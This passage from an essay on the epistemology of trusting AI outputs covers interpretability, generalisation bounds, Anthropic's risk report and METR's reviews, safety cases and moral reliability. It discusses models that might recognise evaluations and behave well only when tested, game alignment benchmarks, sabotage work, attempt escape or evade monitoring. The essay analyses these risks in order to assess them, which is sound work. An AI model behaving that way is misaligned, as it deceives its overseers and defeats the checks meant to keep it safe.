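Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If only true outputs score well, training will tend to preserve whatever computations produce them. This resembles Schechter's explanation of why people reason well, with training in place of evolution.

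An account of this kind can predict failures as well as successes. Anyone who knew that developers had trained the face-classification program mainly on white men's faces could have guessed that it would do worse on others. But to apply the account to an untested question, one has to know what the high-scoring outputs had in common. They may all have been true, and they may also all have been answers people liked.

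Work on alignment training, which developers use to give a model the aims and character they want, suggests that such accounts do not yet predict much. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reported that this training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet Kutasov and colleagues had improved a model's behaviour in a broad audit by training it to give people ethical advice. Until researchers can predict which training will carry over, the fact that developers rewarded honesty in one setting is only weak evidence that the model will be honest in another.

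Outsiders know even less, because they seldom see what a company trained its models on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

### A mechanism inside the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how a small version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the answer is about 92. Another part uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

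This description is simplified, but it covers both parts of an explanation of reliability: how the model reaches its answer and why the answer is right. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the method gives the right answer, even for pairs of numbers that nobody has tested. We can therefore look for mistakes among sums for which the estimate is poor.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. So users can't discover the mechanism just by asking. The researchers' own method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of what the model was doing.

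In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to go further and read a system's beliefs and goals from its mechanisms. Finding that the concept of war is active in a system does not show whether the system represents that a war has started or has war as its goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and similar states. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move would win. He uses "belief" broadly enough to avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds.

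Chalmers describes two ways to work out what a pattern of activity in a network represents. One can ask what it carries information about, and one can ask what the network uses it for. Researchers did both with a network that they had trained to play the board game Othello:

1. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether there was a black piece on a particular square.
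2. The probe succeeded, so the activity carried information about the piece. But this did not show that the network used the information.
3. They changed the activity to the pattern that corresponded to a white piece.
4. The network then made moves that were more suitable for a white piece, which is good evidence that it did use the information.

Most probes test for one proposition at a time, so they can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. The beliefs they find may also be less like human beliefs than they seem. After researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades.

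Suppose interpretability worked perfectly, and someone asked an AI system whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. She could see whether the system believed its answer or was saying something it didn't believe to please her. This would rule out one way for the answer to be wrong, but the belief could still be false, just as a sincere friend can be mistaken. Lindsey and colleagues could see why the model's addition mechanism leads to correct sums because they already knew arithmetic.

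A probe could also go wrong in the same way as the human simulator. If researchers trained it on statements they already knew to be true or false, it might learn to detect what people would accept.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, describes a related argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan. She thinks a model can help people understand something in the world even if they do not know all of the model's inner workings, provided they have enough evidence connecting the model to what it represents. For moral questions, people lack this evidence, and looking inside the model does not supply it.

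### Theorems about new cases

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program will do about as well on new cases as it did in training. In one of the simplest results, training picks one of N possible programs, using n randomly chosen examples:

1. Take one program, chosen before anyone sees the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on the examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²).
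2. The chance that this happens to any of the N programs is therefore at most N × e^(−2nε²).
3. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √((ln N + 3)/(2n)), approximately.
4. So with 95 percent confidence, the true error rate of whichever program training picks is at most ε above its error rate on the examples.

If it takes k bits to specify a program, then N is 2ᵏ. With a million examples, ε is about 6 percentage points for a 10,000-bit program, which is useful to know. For a million-bit program, it rises to about 59 points, too large to be of much use. Large language models have billions of parameters, so this simple theorem implies nothing about them unless someone can describe them in far fewer bits.

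*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) gives a better bound. It shows that as language models and their training data grow together, the gap between performance on the training text and on new text of the same kind should shrink. But performance here means how well the model predicts the next piece of text, and a model that perfectly predicted what people write would also predict their mistakes. The guarantee also covers only text of the same kind, so it would not help the clinic with the new camera.

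The Alignment Research Center is trying to explain the behaviour of a particular network rather than prove something about every network that training might have produced. Its researchers work on heuristic arguments, which are formal but less strict than proofs. In these arguments, they treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For instance, if each of two parts of a network is active half the time, they first estimate that both are active together a quarter of the time, then revise the estimate if they find a link between the parts.

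This approach works only if striking patterns have explanations that people or programs can find. The centre's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a version of this assumption as an exact conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another of the same length and never give the same output for two different inputs. With strings of 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about a thousand of these would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. The conjecture is roughly that every circuit for which none do has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that almost no random circuits have one.

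This conjecture is close to an assumption in Field's argument, that a match too good to be luck should have an explanation. The centre offered it without a proof, and even if it is true, finding the explanation may be very hard. Oh cites results showing that many tasks of this kind, such as finding a small circuit that accounts for a network's behaviour, are computationally intractable in general. These tasks may still be manageable for particular networks.

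The centre is still far from this goal. For *AlgZoo* (2026), the centre's researchers trained tiny networks on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest network they thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had not fully understood one with 432 parameters, despite putting a lot of work into it.

### Too limited to fail

A source can be free of a certain failure because it is too limited to produce it. A thermometer's reading does not depend on what its owner hopes the temperature is, because a thermometer cannot respond to her hopes. Similarly, an AI system that could not predict its checkers' opinions could not adjust its answers to suit them.

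Arguments of this kind have been important in assessing whether AI might cause a catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it has aims that its developers did not intend, and a misaligned model might mislead people or sabotage their work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argued that the risk from misalignment in its models was low. It made several claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
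- They are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed.
- If a model did attempt something catastrophic, safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm.

Anthropic supports the second claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It thinks each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. A model that could recognise tests might behave well in all of them, which would weaken more than one of the four. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

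Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have missed it, the company's belief that the risk was low was insensitive, like that of the archivist with the stuck thermometer.

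The review was fairly light. It relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

Why a system's risk is low affects what we can conclude about later models. A system causes a catastrophe only if it attempts something catastrophic, can do it, and gets past the safeguards. The table gives invented probabilities for three systems that are equally safe today, and shows what would happen if a successor could do anything it attempted.

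| Main reason the risk is low | Attempts it | Is able to do it | Gets past safeguards | Risk today | Risk from the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Safeguards | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Training | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The risk becomes a hundred times greater in the first case and doubles in the other two. This comparison overstates the advantage of safeguards and training, because it assumes they would work equally well on the successor. A more capable system might be better at evading monitoring, and alignment training often does not carry over to new situations. Still, developers at least try to preserve safeguards and good training from one model to the next, whereas they try to remove limits on ability.

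In this case, the capabilities were already changing. In June, METR (2026) had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic. On 23 September, four weeks before Jurkovic and colleagues published their review, METR (2026) reported that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

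The separate risk that AI might automate AI research shows the same pattern. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Some people inside Anthropic also distinguish sharply between present and future models. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones. (The name is the username of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company.)

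### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Companies in other dangerous industries already write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning training of their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power.

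OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes how the company has begun to do this. Each model must be reviewed before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The most advanced models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Containment also makes a system unable to do harm, but through limits in its surroundings, and it too must be tested again with each stronger model.

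A test score supports a conclusion only when combined with other premises. Suppose a model makes no attempt to escape in 3,000 independent tests. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it would attempt to escape in fewer than about 0.1 percent of similar cases. To conclude that staff can safely use the model, the developer must also argue that its good behaviour did not depend on recognising the tests, and that the staff's tasks will resemble the tests. Either premise could be false even if the score is accurate, and reviewers can challenge the premises more easily if the developer states them.

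METR's reviews of earlier Anthropic reports contain challenges of this sort. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed the company's argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of evaluations might have weakened the evidence that it was aligned. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. An argument can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true. A list of scores would have given METR less to assess than these arguments did.

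Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to focus on verifying safety cases. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute cleanly. She would prefer investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. Gathering evidence is compatible with working on safety cases, since trying to write one may show which evidence is missing.

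A developer could write a similar case for the truth of a system's answers. For uncheckable questions, the case would need the premise that whatever makes the system right about checkable questions also makes it right about these. In mathematics and morality, defending that premise raises Field's challenge again.

### Field's demand applied to AI

Field requires only that an explanation of a source's reliability not seem impossible in principle, so opacity alone is not enough to undermine trust in a neural network.

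AI models can identify sex from photographs of the retina, though nobody knows all the features they use. Men's and women's eyes must differ in some way that affects the photographs, and the photographs affected the network during training. Training is a causal process, and developers can record every step. An explanation of the models' reliability may be too long or complicated for people to find, but nothing suggests that there isn't one.

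Similarly, training that rewards working programs and valid proofs will favour good reasoning, because a system that reasons badly will tend to write programs that crash and proofs that a checker rejects. This explains how the system came to reason reliably without assuming that the people who wrote its training data reasoned reliably too.

Moral answers are different if the system learned to give them from human judgements. The obvious explanation of its reliability would then have two steps:

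1. Training made the system's moral answers tend to agree with people's moral judgements.
2. People's moral judgements tend to agree with the moral truth.

Training explains why an AI system's moral judgments match human ones, but not why human judgments match the moral truth. For a moral realist, explaining that second match is the problem that Street raised and Enoch tried to solve. Field's argument implies that anyone who finds human moral reliability impossible to explain should think the same of the system's, unless the system has some other way to learn the moral truth.

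A system could do better than its teachers by averaging out their mistakes, but only if the teachers already tend towards the truth, which is the second step again. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, so a system that learned to give the majority's answer would be much more reliable than any one of them. But if each person has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Averaging also helps much less if people's mistakes have a common cause, such as evolution or a shared culture.

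The same problem arises for the axioms of mathematics, which an AI system learns from mathematicians. If a platonist can't explain why mathematicians chose true axioms, the system's training won't explain it either. Balaguer's full-blooded platonism would solve the problem for both the mathematicians and the system. On Carlsmith's standard of what people would endorse on reflection, there may be no independent moral truth for the second step to explain.

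In one respect, a moral realist may find it harder to defend an AI system's moral beliefs than her own. Clarke-Doane's reply to Field relies on the idea that people could not easily have had different beliefs. But an AI system's developers could easily have chosen different texts, graders or principles, and the system might then have given different moral answers with the same confidence. Even if human moral beliefs are safe, the realist would still have to show that training passed them on safely.

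The system's agreement with people also cannot help to show that people are right. If it learned its moral views from people, the two would agree whether or not those views were true. Similarly, a dipstick marked by copying a petrol gauge would agree with the gauge even if the gauge were wrong.
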